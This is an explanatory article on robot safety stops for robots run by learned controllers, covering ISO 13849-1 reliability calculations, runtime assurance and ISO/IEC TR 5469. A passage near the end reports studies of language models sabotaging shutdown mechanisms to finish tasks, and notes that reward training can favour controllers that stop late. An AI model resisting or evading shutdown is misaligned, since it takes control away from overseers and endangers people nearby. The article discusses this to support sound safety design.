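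To check the result, a technician lets the robot press or strike a measuring device fitted with a spring and padding that imitate the body part. DGUV does not allow the test to rely on any force or speed limit that is not a safety function. Even if a learned controller has handled parcels gently in every trial, the technician must therefore test the highest speed and force that the safety-rated limits allow.

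A robot arm that has stopped with its brakes on can keep a person's hand clamped. DGUV therefore requires a way for the person to get free, such as a switch that releases the brakes.

### A simple checker for a complex controller

Computer scientists call this arrangement the Simplex architecture or, more broadly, runtime assurance. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the machine. A simple checker repeatedly tests the machine's state against a fixed rule, and a trusted fallback takes over when the machine fails the test. In the parcel cell, the learned controller is the complex part, the safety controller is the checker, and braking followed by Safe Torque Off is the fallback.

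A checker that can switch the robot from its complex controller to a fallback guarantees safety only if the fallback always takes over early enough. A state is recoverable if the fallback can keep the robot out of harmful states from there on. The checker may leave the complex controller in charge only if, whatever that controller commands, the robot cannot do harm before the fallback could next take effect and is certain to be in a recoverable state at that point. If the robot starts in a recoverable state, these conditions ensure that the fallback can always take over in time to prevent harm.

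A designer can easily set a position limit that triggers the stop too late. Suppose an arm is moving at 1 metre per second towards a boundary it must not cross, and it can brake at 2.5 metres per second squared. If the checker reacts only when the arm reaches the boundary, the arm will overshoot, because braking takes 20 cm. If the checker and drives need a tenth of a second to react, the arm travels another 10 cm, for a total of 30 cm. The learned controller might also accelerate the arm during that tenth of a second. If it can accelerate the arm as hard as the arm can brake, the stop could take about 43 cm, so the checker's threshold has to be that far from the boundary.

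This argument is attractive because it requires no assumptions about the learned controller. It does require that the sensors are accurate to within a known error, the brakes achieve the expected deceleration, and no single fault can disable the checker or the fallback along with the complex controller. The fallback must also be simple enough to trust, which rules out cutting the power to a walking robot.

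The checker causes needless stops because it has to allow for the worst that could happen next, and usually something milder happens. A person walking past the arm may have no intention of turning towards it, but a checker that allows for a sudden turn will slow or stop the arm anyway.

### An experiment with fewer needless stops

Parma and colleagues tried to reduce this drawback on a ceiling-mounted Universal Robots UR10e arm. A camera tracked 18 points on a person's body, and a radar sensor double-checked the person's position. For comparison, the team used a conventional speed and separation filter, which slows the arm along its planned path and assumes the person keeps walking at a constant speed.

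Their own filter also uses the person's measured acceleration. It predicts how close the person and the arm would come if the arm braked now, then subtracts the required minimum of 25 cm to get the safety margin. The filter accepts a command only if the margin shrinks no faster than a fixed multiple of its current size, a rule known as a control barrier function. With a multiple of 9.65 per second, a 10 cm margin may shrink at up to 97 cm per second, but a 1 cm margin at less than 10 cm per second. The arm can therefore approach a person quickly at first but has to slow down as the margin runs out.

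The team tested two versions. One follows the planned movement as closely as the rule permits and may dodge in any direction. The other can also slow down along the planned path but must stay within a set distance of it. If the second version finds no command that meets all its constraints, it brakes the arm as hard as possible, much like the fallback in a Simplex design.

| Result in a 15,000-second simulation | Conventional filter | Free to dodge | Slows and stays near the path |
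|---|---|---|---|
| Laps completed | 41 | 994 | 789 |
| Target points reached | 100% | 62.91% | 92.91% |
| Average share of planned speed | 15% | Not applicable | 81% |

The conventional filter took about six minutes per lap, compared with 19 seconds for the version that slows and stays near the path. It would lose much less time in a cell where people only occasionally come close. The version free to dodge was the fastest, but it missed more than a third of its target points and swung into the person's working area.

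The lap counts come only from the simulation, which replayed recorded human movements. On the real arm, the tool strayed from its path by an average of 1.1 cm with the version that stays near the path and 2.3 cm with the other. This is a reduction of about half, compared with 63% in the simulation.

Parma and colleagues conclude that their approach "mathematically guarantees safety", but their test shows that this guarantee depends heavily on its assumptions. The real arm was sometimes moving towards the person when the safety margin was already negative, because the person had moved faster than the filter estimated and the arm could not reverse immediately. The software also failed to find a command in time in 0.0004% of its cycles and repeated the previous one. At 500 cycles per second, this would happen about once every eight minutes.

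The filter ran in Python on a desktop processor, so an installation like this would still need a separate protective stop. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger minimum distance to allow for errors in estimating how people move. This would make the arm slow down sooner, reducing the time saved.

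## How reliable must a stop be, and how is that calculated?

How reliable a stop must be depends on how badly the machine could hurt someone, how often people come within its reach, and whether they could get away in time. ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, converts these three factors into a required Performance Level (PL), a grade from a (lowest) to e (highest). The designer then calculates the planned circuit's PL, which must be at least as high as the required PL.

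### From risk to a required level

The standard uses a risk graph, a decision tree with three forks. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer et al., 2019) explains how to choose at each fork. Severity is S1 if the injury would normally heal and S2 if it would be permanent or fatal. Exposure is F2 if people reach into the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes or spend more than 5% of the operating time there, otherwise F1. Avoidance is P1 if a person has a realistic chance of escaping and P2 if not.

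| Severity | Exposure | Required PL if escape is possible (P1) | Required PL if it is hardly possible (P2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | F1 | a | b |
| S1 | F2 | b | c |
| S2 | F1 | c | d |
| S2 | F2 | d | e |

Suppose the parcel cell jams ten times in an eight-hour shift, and the technician's arm is inside for half a minute each time. The robot arm could crush the technician against the frame, so the severity is S2. The technician reaches in about every 48 minutes and is in danger for five minutes of the shift, about 1% of the operating time, so the exposure is F1. ZVEI's *Safety of machinery* (2022), a guide from the German electrical industry association, describes a scoring scheme for avoidance from a draft revision of the standard. In that scheme, a speed above 1,000 mm per second is enough for P2, because it typically leaves no chance of escape. The robot arm moves at 2,000 mm per second,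 so it rates P2, and the combination of S2, F1 and P2 means its protective stop needs PL d.

If parcels jammed every ten minutes, the exposure would be F2 and the stop would need PL e. If a separate safety function held the arm to 250 mm per second, the technician might have time to pull back, and PL c could be enough. Hauke and colleagues allow the designer to count such a function, but the speed limit then needs its own required PL. The designer cannot count a learned controller that usually moves the arm slowly, because it may fail.

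The designer may lower the result by one level if a dangerous event is unlikely, such as when comparable machines have a good accident record. But that record may be good because those machines already have reliable stops. Hauke and colleagues therefore do not let the level fall below that of the comparable machines. Paper-cutting guillotines, for example, rarely injure people, but their safety functions already reach PL e, so a new guillotine also needs PL e.

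### What the levels mean in numbers

Each PL corresponds to a range of PFHD, the average probability per hour that a safety function fails dangerously. A failure is dangerous if the arm would not stop when it should. A fault that stops the arm needlessly interrupts production but does not count toward PFHD.

IEC 62061, a parallel standard, grades safety functions by Safety Integrity Level (SIL) instead. The table's ranges and its matches between the two scales come from ZVEI. The years are the inverse of the PFHD, converted from hours, for a machine that is on all year.

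| PL | PFHD (per hour) | Average time to a dangerous failure | Matching SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years | None |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years | None |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 2 |
| e | Below 10⁻⁷ | More than 1,140 years | 3 |

SIL 1 and PL c match only loosely at the lower end, because SIL 1 permits a PFHD of up to 10⁻⁵, while PL c ends at 3 × 10⁻⁶. At the upper end, the highest permitted failure rate falls by a factor of ten if the designer of the parcel cell decides on F2 instead of F1.

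### The four inputs

The calculation starts with the circuit's category, which describes how the circuit is structured and how it behaves when a part fails. These categories are unrelated to stop categories 0, 1 and 2.

| Circuit category | Structure | Effect of one dangerous fault | Highest PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel | The stop can fail | b |
| 1 | One channel of parts proven in safety use | The stop can fail, but this is less likely | c |
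| 2 | One channel that separate equipment tests regularly | The stop can fail until the next test | d |
| 3 | Usually two channels, with detection of some faults | The stop still works, but undetected faults can add up | e |
| 4 | Usually two channels, with detection of nearly all faults | The stop still works, even if undetected faults add up | e |

Hauke and colleagues say that complex electronics such as microprocessors generally do not qualify as proven parts. A stop that depends on one ordinary, untested computer is therefore in category B and cannot exceed PL b, however good the computer is. Running the same check twice on that computer does not create a second channel, because one hardware fault could disable both copies.

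The second input is the mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD) of each channel. If parts fail at a constant rate, the MTTFD is the inverse of that rate, and a channel's rate is the sum of its parts' rates. A channel made of one part with an MTTFD of 100 years and another with 50 has an MTTFD of 1 / (1/100 + 1/50), or about 33 years. In the standard, 3 to 10 years counts as low, 10 to 30 as medium and 30 to 100 as high. The value is capped at 100 years, or 2,500 in category 4, so that very good parts cannot make up for a poor structure.

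An MTTFD is an average, not a guaranteed lifetime. Contactors, for example, wear out with use, so their manufacturers state a B10D value, the number of operations after which 10% have failed dangerously. If that value is a million operations and a contactor switches 100,000 times a year, it reaches the 10% point after ten years. At a constant failure rate, 10% of parts fail dangerously within about a tenth of the MTTFD, so the MTTFD is about 100 years. But the contactor still has to be replaced after ten years, because its failure rate is no longer constant once it wears out.

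If the two channels differ, the standard combines their values M₁ and M₂ as follows:

MTTFD = ⅔ × (M₁ + M₂ − 1 / (1/M₁ + 1/M₂))

The expression in brackets is the average time until both channels have failed if nobody repairs the first one to fail. For two equal channels, this is one and a half times the value for one, so multiplying by two-thirds converts it back to a single-channel figure. Channels with values of 100 and 30 years give a result of about 71 years.

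Diagnostic coverage, the third input, is the share of dangerous failures that the system detects. The standard classes 60% to 90% as low, 90% to 99% as medium and 99% or more as high. According to ZVEI, a contactor has no diagnostic coverage on its own. It can reach 99% if another device reads its mechanically linked feedback contact and reacts to a fault. Detection counts only if it leads to a safe state in time. In category 2, the diagnostic tests normally have to run at least 100 times as often as the stop, or immediately whenever something triggers the stop.

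The fourth input concerns common-cause failures, where one event, such as a flood in the control cabinet or a voltage surge, disables both channels. Because such events are hard to quantify, the standard uses a checklist of eight countermeasures worth 100 points in total. Protection against contamination and electromagnetic interference earns 25 points, using different technologies in the two channels earns 20, and keeping their signal paths apart earns 15. A designer gets no points for a partly completed measure and needs at least 65 for categories 2 to 4.

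Hauke and colleagues explain that the standard's simplified method takes a pass to mean a common-cause share, β, of 2%, so two in every hundred dangerous failures of one channel also disable the other. At 10% or more, they write, a second channel adds almost no benefit.

### A Siemens emergency stop, worked through

Ding and colleagues compare their humanoid with a conventional Siemens emergency stop and cite figures for the stop. The stop has three parts: a button, a fail-safe controller and a pair of contactors. All three have to work, so the stop's failure rate is the sum of theirs.

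| Part of the stop | PFHD under ISO 13849-1 | PFHD under IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (button) | 0.906 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.119 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Evaluation (controller with its input and output modules) | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction (two contactors) | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 12.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

Both totals are well below 10⁻⁷, so the stop achieves PL e and SIL 3. The electronics account for about two-thirds of the ISO 13849-1 total: 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the processor and its safety protocol, 1 × 10⁻⁹ for the input module and 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the output module.

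The same contactors look five times worse under IEC 62061, probably because the IEC calculation uses a cautious β of 10%, five times the 2% built into the simplified ISO method. The button looks better under IEC 62061, apparently because the ISO method caps MTTFD at 2,500 years. A channel at that cap fails dangerously at a rate of 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and 2% of that is almost exactly the ISO figure for the button. So in both cases, nearly all the calculated risk comes from events that disable both channels at once. The figures therefore depend heavily on β, which engineers estimate from a checklist rather than measure.

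A PFHD of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years of continuous operation, or 9,200 years with the IEC total. These figures do not predict how long a stop will last, because the calculation assumes a service life of 20 years. Over that period, the chance of a dangerous failure is about 1 in 780. If 10,000 such stops were in use all year round, about two would fail dangerously every three years. A dangerous failure can cause an accident only if someone needs the stop before the fault is found.

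The PFHD also covers only the path from the button to the contactors. If an arm could sink when its motors lose torque, Hauke and colleagues would also include the brakes. The PFHD doesn't measure whether the arm stops quickly enough, so a light curtain placed too close to the arm has the same PFHD as one at the correct distance.

The result also depends on how the designer defines the safety function. Suppose an arm has six joints, each with a drive whose shut-off path has a PFHD of 2 × 10⁻⁸. If all six have to stop to protect the technician, their combined PFHD is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is too high for PL e even without the button and the controller. Under some conditions, the standard lets the designer assess the movement of each machine part separately. Hauke and colleagues give the example of a large machine with 20 emergency-stop buttons and 50 drives. The designer counts one button, the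 controller and only the three drives that endanger a person at the worst location.

Siemens' figures apply only to the parts in its example. Ding and colleagues say they would have to recalculate the values for the safety devices in their own cell. The walking robot's reaction to the stop command has no PFHD.

### Failures that the calculation leaves out

PFHD covers random hardware failures, such as a contact that welds shut or a transistor that breaks down. It doesn't cover systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, design, manufacture or use. Only changing the product or how people use it can eliminate those. Suppose the designer of the parcel cell specifies that the light curtain stops the arm but forgets the conveyor. A technician could lose a finger in the conveyor even though every component works, and the designer's mistake wouldn't change the PFHD.

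All software failures are systematic, because programs do not wear out. Hauke and colleagues cite an estimate that ordinary software has about 25 errors per 1,000 lines of code and well-written software has two or three. At the lower rate, a 2,000-line safety program would contain four to six errors. A second channel running the same program would contain the same errors, so both channels could fail on the same input. Using different programs or technologies in the two channels reduces this risk, and Hauke and colleagues consider this diversity a major benefit.

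Two identical channels can also share a hardware weakness. If both use standard industrial controllers, too high a supply voltage could make them fail together, so the designer has to protect against overvoltage separately.

Since nobody can calculate a reliable rate for design mistakes, the standards control how engineers work. The engineers first write a specification for each safety function, including its trigger, its response time and what happens when the power fails. ZVEI calls this the most important document, because any error in it carries into every later step. Ideally, someone who did not write it should check it. The engineers then design the software in modules, test each module, test the modules together, and compare the finished program with the specification. IEC 62061 requires someone independent of the developers to do the final validation. Learned controllers do not fit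 this method, partly because nobody can write a full specification of this kind for them.

Safety software also has to stay separate from the machine's ordinary software. Engineers may write both with the same tools, but the ordinary program must not overwrite safety signals or take priority over them. For example, Hauke and colleagues forbid linking the two with a logical OR. With an OR, the arm could run whenever either program permitted it, so the ordinary program could keep it moving after a stop.

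### What the robot standard requires

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 set a single level for robots' safety functions, PL d with a category 3 circuit. SICK's *More safety for humans and machines* describes this as a blanket requirement that often applied regardless of the robot's type or task.

The 2025 edition sets a default level for each function. IBF Solutions lists PL d or SIL 2 for the protective stop, the enabling switch and reduced speed, but only PL c or SIL 1 for the emergency stop. The default for the protective stop matches the risk graph result for the parcel cell. A designer can choose a different level with a more comprehensive risk assessment and more documentation. For Class I robots, the weakest category, the level is usually PL b.

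An emergency stop at PL c may fail dangerously up to three times as often as one at PL d. The default is lower because the emergency stop is a backup. Hauke and colleagues note that such complementary measures do not formally need a PL, but that an emergency stop still needs a level that suits the risk because it has to work when other safeguards have failed or someone has bypassed them. A designer can often use the same safety controller and contactors for both kinds of stop, which gives the emergency stop a higher level at little extra cost. The dangerous failure rate in the Siemens example is about 400 times lower than the limit for PL c.

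Sources disagree about how binding the list is. IBF Solutions says it is in an informative, non-binding annex. But IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026) lists the annex on performance requirements in Part 2 as normative, meaning anyone who claims to follow the standard must apply it. The table of contents in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) also marks the annex on safety functions in Part 1 as normative. The defaults are therefore probably binding unless the designer uses the permitted alternative. ISO adds that its robot standard takes precedence where it differs from a more general standard. The robot standard's levels therefore override a different result from the general risk graph.

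The new edition may also allow circuits with a single channel. In KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview about the draft, two of the automation company's safety specialists list three ways to meet the minimum: still PL d with category 3, SIL 2 with a structure that can tolerate one hardware fault, or SIL 2 with a PFHD below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷. The third option does not require a second channel, and its PFHD limit is less than half the upper limit for PL d. One of the specialists, Markus Winter, asks whether future robots will have single-channel safety systems. Such a system could meet the numerical limit, but one undetected fault might disable the stop.

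### Validation and periodic checks

Before the robot goes into service, someone has to check that the finished stop does what the specification requires and reaches the required PL. This validation starts with an analysis of the circuit diagrams, parts data and fault lists, and adds tests, including simulated faults, where the analysis is not sufficient. In the parcel cell, an engineer could disconnect one of the emergency button's channels, connect the two channels to each other to imitate a damaged cable, or simulate a welded contactor. Each time, the arm should stop or be unable to restart. The engineer also has to measure how long the arm takes to stop and how far it travels, which a mandatory ISO annex covers.

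How often the two channels need testing once the robot is in use depends on their parts. Suppose two contactors each have an MTTFD of 30 years, so that each fails dangerously at a rate λ of 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Either one can fail first, at a combined rate of 2λ. On average, the other then has half the test interval T in which to fail before a test finds the fault. The two therefore fail independently within the same interval at a rate of 2λ × λT/2 = λ²T. Adding a common-cause share of 2% gives a rough estimate:

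PFHD ≈ λ²T + 0.02λ

If a monthly test finds every fault, the result is about 8.7 × 10⁻⁸, which is within PL e. With a yearly test, it is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is only PL d. Hauke and colleagues cite rules for relays and contactors that follow the same pattern, with at least one test a month for PL e and at least one a year for PL d with category 3.

Electronic self-tests can run in the background, so they can be much more frequent. Hauke and colleagues recommend at least one per shift for category 3 and at least one per hour for category 4. They prefer automatic tests to manual ones because people skip manual tests when they are busy or poorly informed.

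According to ZVEI, ISO 13849-1 does not cover safety functions that operate less than once a year, so an emergency button that nobody presses for years falls outside the standard. ZVEI suggests forcing at least one operation a year, which keeps the stop within the conditions under which its PFHD is valid.

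## Why not let the learned controller do the stopping?

A learned controller can stop a robot, and a good one may do so many times a day, but safety engineers do not count this as the protective stop. It is hard to test such a controller for long enough to show that it fails rarely enough. The same mistake that sends an arm towards a technician's hand can also prevent the stop. An inspector has no written rule to check, and software trained to complete a task may continue despite a stop command. These arguments differ in strength, and some also apply to ordinary software.

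### How much testing a low failure rate takes

Suppose an engineer runs a learned stop for n hours and sees no dangerous failure. If the stop fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−λn). This chance drops below 5% once λ × n exceeds 3, so the engineer can say with 95% confidence that

λ ≤ 3/n

Showing a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the threshold for PL e, takes 30 million hours of testing. That is about 3,400 years for one robot, or 3.4 years for 1,000 robots running day and night. If one dangerous failure occurs during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/n and the required testing to 47 million hours. If the engineer retrains the network to correct the fault, then strictly speaking the count starts again, because the old hours belong to a different network.

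Two papers from 1993 set out this problem for ordinary software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA's Butler and Finelli considered a system whose maximum allowed probability of failure during a ten-hour mission is 10⁻⁹. A system at that limit runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

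Butler and Finelli also examined a possible shortcut, fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the falling failure rate. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In the test data for one command and control system, the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. They also calculate that, for someone with no other knowledge of the program, 1,000 hours without a failure gives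 only even odds of another 1,000 without one.

Robots do not need to be as reliable as aircraft, however. Butler and Finelli call failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour "ultrareliability" and rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ moderate. PL e is in the ultrareliable range, but PL d, the default for a robot's protective stop, is in the moderate range. A large manufacturer could show a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit of PL d, by running 1,000 robots for about four months without a dangerous failure.

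Testers can also save time by staging the events that matter. At ten jams per eight-hour shift, the technician reaches into the parcel cell 3.75 million times in 3 million hours. A test rig that presented a dummy hand every ten seconds would simulate that many reaches in about 14 months. Butler and Finelli accept that such accelerated testing can work for a system that seldom receives an input, but they exclude the fast real-time systems they study.

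The tests also have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment to another. Millions of trials with the same gloved dummy hand reveal little about how the stop will respond to a bare forearm in low sunlight. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) adds that cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt is then about whether the simulator and the pass/fail check are accurate. It also rejects the common reading that their first paper set a fixed numerical limit on the reliability anyone can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Most companies therefore have no realistic chance of showing that a learned stop meets PL e by testing alone. At PL d, testing is expensive and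 its results are only as good as the test conditions.

### Ordinary software has the same problem

Both 1993 papers are about conventional programs, and nobody tests a safety controller for 30 million hours either. A defender of learned stops can fairly ask why engineers trust conventional software but not learned software.

A developer's good record is only modest evidence that the next program will be reliable enough. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable program in all of n projects, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success in the next project at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this is 11 in 12. In 2011 they called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, still did not agree on how reliable a program is when its developers follow the recommended practices. According to *Software Reliability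 and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard recommends statistical testing but also states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. The grade of an ordinary safety program therefore depends partly on engineering judgement.

That judgement is easier when the program is simple. Suppose a safety program stops the arm if any of ten contacts opens. An engineer can try all 1,024 combinations of open and closed contacts in an afternoon, then check the timing and the reset separately. A colour image of only 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 values, each with 256 possible levels. The number of possible images has more than 72,000 digits, so no test can cover a meaningful share of them.

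A stop's simplicity matters more here than whether it is built in hardware. Littlewood and Strigini reject hardware as a general cure for software faults, because a hardware version of an equally complex function may be just as hard to validate. Hardware can help indirectly by discouraging designers from adding functions. By this reasoning, putting a neural network on a dedicated chip would not make it easier to trust, but a short program in a safety controller can be a sound basis for a stop.

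### One mistake can cause the movement and prevent the stop

Suppose the parcel robot's network recognizes 999 of every 1,000 hands, and the arm moves towards a hand only when the network has mistaken it for part of a parcel. Despite its high average success rate, the network would then fail every time a stop was necessary, because it would not have recognized the hand.

A rough calculation shows how much a separate stop adds. Suppose the learned controller drives the arm at an unrecognized hand once every 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks of continuous work. If the same network is responsible for stopping, every such event can injure the technician. Suppose a separate light curtain and safety controller fail dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the worst that PL d allows. With a yearly test that finds any fault, this stop would be out of action 0.44% of the time on average. The arm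 would then reach the hand about once every 26 years instead of every six weeks.

This result assumes that the two systems fail independently, and Butler and Finelli show how much that assumption can matter. They consider three versions of a program that vote on every output, where each version fails once in a million runs. At one run per second, independent versions would produce a wrong majority about once in 90 million hours. Without independence, the rate could be anything from zero to about once in 100 hours.

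Experiments with ordinary programs show that we can't assume separately written versions will fail independently. In a well-known experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of the same program and ran each on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input much more often than chance would explain. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

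A second neural network that watches the first could have the same weakness, because a brown sleeve against brown cardboard is difficult for any system that relies on colour. Long testing would not necessarily expose the problem. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, two versions of a program fail together a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent, yet a 100-year test would probably not show them failing together.

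Designers can reduce the overlap. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. It suggests making redundant AI systems differ through measures such as separate teams, training data, labelling rules, computers and types of sensor. It also permits a monitor that uses AI, if the designer can justify how independent the monitor is from the system it watches. A light curtain reduces the overlap further than most pairs of networks do, because an opaque sleeve blocks infrared light whatever colour the sleeve is.

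### No written rule to inspect

TR 5469 notes that many AI systems are deterministic once training has ended, so the common complaint among engineers that neural networks lack determinism is usually inaccurate. With fixed parameters and suitable hardware, the same image produces the same output, and the designer can set a maximum computing time. A learned stop could therefore be deterministic in the sense that matters for calculating a safety distance.

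A learned controller has no specification to check it against. The safety program in the parcel cell implements a requirement that an inspector can read, such as "stop the arm within 0.3 seconds of any interruption of the light curtain". For a trained network, the closest equivalent is the training images and the formula that scored the network's answers. Neither contains a line specifying how to treat gloved hands, so an inspector cannot trace that behaviour back to a requirement and check it.

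Fixing one fault in a learned controller can also cause others. If an ordinary safety program ignores one of its inputs, a programmer can usually add the missing condition without changing the rest of the code. Engineers can retrain a network that misses gloved hands by adding thousands of pictures of gloves, but the new parameters may make it worse at recognizing bare forearms, so they have to repeat the tests for every hazard.

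Small changes in a network's input can greatly change its output. TR 5469 cites research in which stickers on an object caused an image-recognition system to make serious errors. Designers can add a detector for unfamiliar images, but simple limits on the input are unlikely to reveal all the gaps in the training data. The network's confidence is also an unreliable warning, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

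Research on explaining neural networks may weaken this objection. If engineers could fully explain a network's behaviour, TR 5469 would let them treat it much like conventional software. They could also extract a useful rule from the network and program it as ordinary code. But TR 5469 describes requiring a sufficient explanation of every decision as impractical for now, and explaining one layer of a network does not show that the other layers behave safely.

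A written rule can also leave out a hazard, such as the conveyor in the parcel cell. But an inspector has a better chance of noticing a hazard missing from a page of requirements than one missing from a million training images.

### When a stop conflicts with the task

Stopping reduces the number of parcels the robot sorts, so if a company trains it with a reward for each parcel, every pause lowers the reward. If the penalty for coming close to a hand is too small, training will favour a controller that stops late or rarely. This can happen even if the controller has no wish to avoid being stopped, because training strengthens whatever raises the score. People may not notice the problem until a hand is in the robot's way.

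More general AI systems may also interfere with the stop itself. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that several leading language models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in some cases despite explicit instructions to leave it alone.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a less dramatic explanation for results of this kind. It re-examines a test from Palisade Research, the group behind the shutdown finding. The models were told to complete some maths problems and to allow a shutdown, but these instructions conflicted and the prompt did not make clear which took priority. When the researchers explicitly prioritised the shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied every time when the prompt added that a newer model would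 replace it.

The explanation is persuasive for that test but does not settle the general question. Palisade's own clearer instructions had reduced the resistance without eliminating it. Google DeepMind found those instructions less effective than its own wording, but did not claim that its wording would work everywhere. One commenter objected that a clear instruction may only outweigh, rather than remove, the model's reasoning that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing, and that developers cannot write such an instruction for every situation. The Google DeepMind researchers consider the behaviour a legitimate concern, but they see it more as a sign of accidents caused by misunderstood instructions than of models pursuing their own aims.

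The dispute makes little difference to robot design, because an arm that keeps moving can injure a technician whether its instructions were ambiguous or its controller resists being stopped. Safe Torque Off (STO) works in both cases, provided that the controller cannot alter the safety settings. However, these experiments involved language models in computer environments. A network that only converts camera images into gripper positions may have no information about its stop circuit and no way to act on it. For that kind of robot, the incentive argument is therefore weaker than the arguments about testing and common causes. It matters more for a robot whose tasks come from a language model with access to the robot's other software.

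### Letting learned perception add stops

Leaving learned perception out of the stop entirely would lose a safety benefit, because a camera and a trained network might detect hazards that fixed rules miss. A laser scanner that monitors a plane near the floor can detect a technician's legs but not an arm that reaches in above the beam. It also cannot distinguish a cushion from a knife in the gripper.

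Designers can keep much of that benefit by letting the learned system request a stop but never cancel one. The arm then moves only while both the safety controller and the learned system permit it. The light curtain still works if the network misses a hand, and the network can stop the arm if it detects someone the light curtain has missed. The designer must not use this extra protection to justify moving the light curtain closer or lowering its PL, because the cell's safety would then depend on the network.

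The drawback is more needless stops. A network that checks ten images per second checks 36,000 per hour. With one false alarm per million images, it would stop the arm about every 28 hours, which a factory could probably accept. With one per 10,000, it would stop the arm about every 17 minutes, and the staff would soon want to switch the network off. Slowing the arm instead of stopping it makes false alarms less disruptive. A walking robot needs more care, since software may first have to judge whether it can stop without falling.

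Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to want the reverse arrangement, in which a network keeps the arm running if it classifies the object in the light curtain as a parcel. This would prevent many needless stops. But if the network misclassified a forearm as a parcel, it would cancel a stop that the technician needed, so it would have to be as reliable as the rest of the protective stop.

### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI in safety functions

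TR 5469, which ISO and IEC published in January 2024, sorts uses of AI along two scales. The usage level describes how closely the AI is involved in a safety function. Here are the levels, with examples from the parcel cell:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make decisions automatically | A network decides whether a forearm or a parcel has interrupted the light curtain |
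| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system but cannot make decisions automatically | A network looks for signs of wear in the brakes and reports them |
| B1 | Helps only during development, and the resulting function can make decisions automatically | An AI tool generates part of the stop program |
| B2 | Helps only during development, and the resulting function cannot make decisions automatically | An AI tool helps to develop a wear display for technicians |
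| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller avoids people, so the arm needs fewer protective stops |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because of separation and control of its behaviour | A learned controller selects parcels, and the stop assumes the worst it could command |

The other scale concerns how well engineers can assess the technology. Class I covers AI, such as a simple formula whose values an engineer chose by hand, that can be developed and reviewed under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are enough only when combined with additional methods of testing and design. For Class III, no known methods are enough. Deep neural networks usually belong in Class II or III, although the conventional software libraries they run on can be in Class I.

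At levels A1 to C, Class I technology can follow existing standards, Class II needs additional requirements suited to the use, and Class III has no accepted approach. At level D, existing standards apply to every class. Learning has to end during development except at level D, where a system may keep learning while in use.

Separation is very attractive because if a designer can keep the parcel robot's learned controller at level D, nobody has to explain or certify the network for the stop to be acceptable. But running the controller on its own computer may not be enough to keep it at that level. The report's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, and a learned controller can do that by moving the arm towards people more often. The designer can deal with this by rating the stop as if the controller always commanded the highest speed and never avoided anyone.

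For AI that does affect safety, TR 5469 describes several protective designs. One resembles the Simplex architecture, with a monitor that can switch to a simpler backup. In another, a conventional supervisor keeps the AI's outputs within a safe range. If the range is too narrow, the robot follows the supervisor's limits almost exactly and the AI adds little.

TR 5469 offers guidance, not a certification scheme. The certification company Nemko notes that it does not match uses of AI to particular safety integrity levels (SILs). It also had few machinery rules to build on. A 2021 ISO/IEC report on machine learning in machinery excludes safety-related sensors and controls that use AI, and TR 5469 notes that some functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI.

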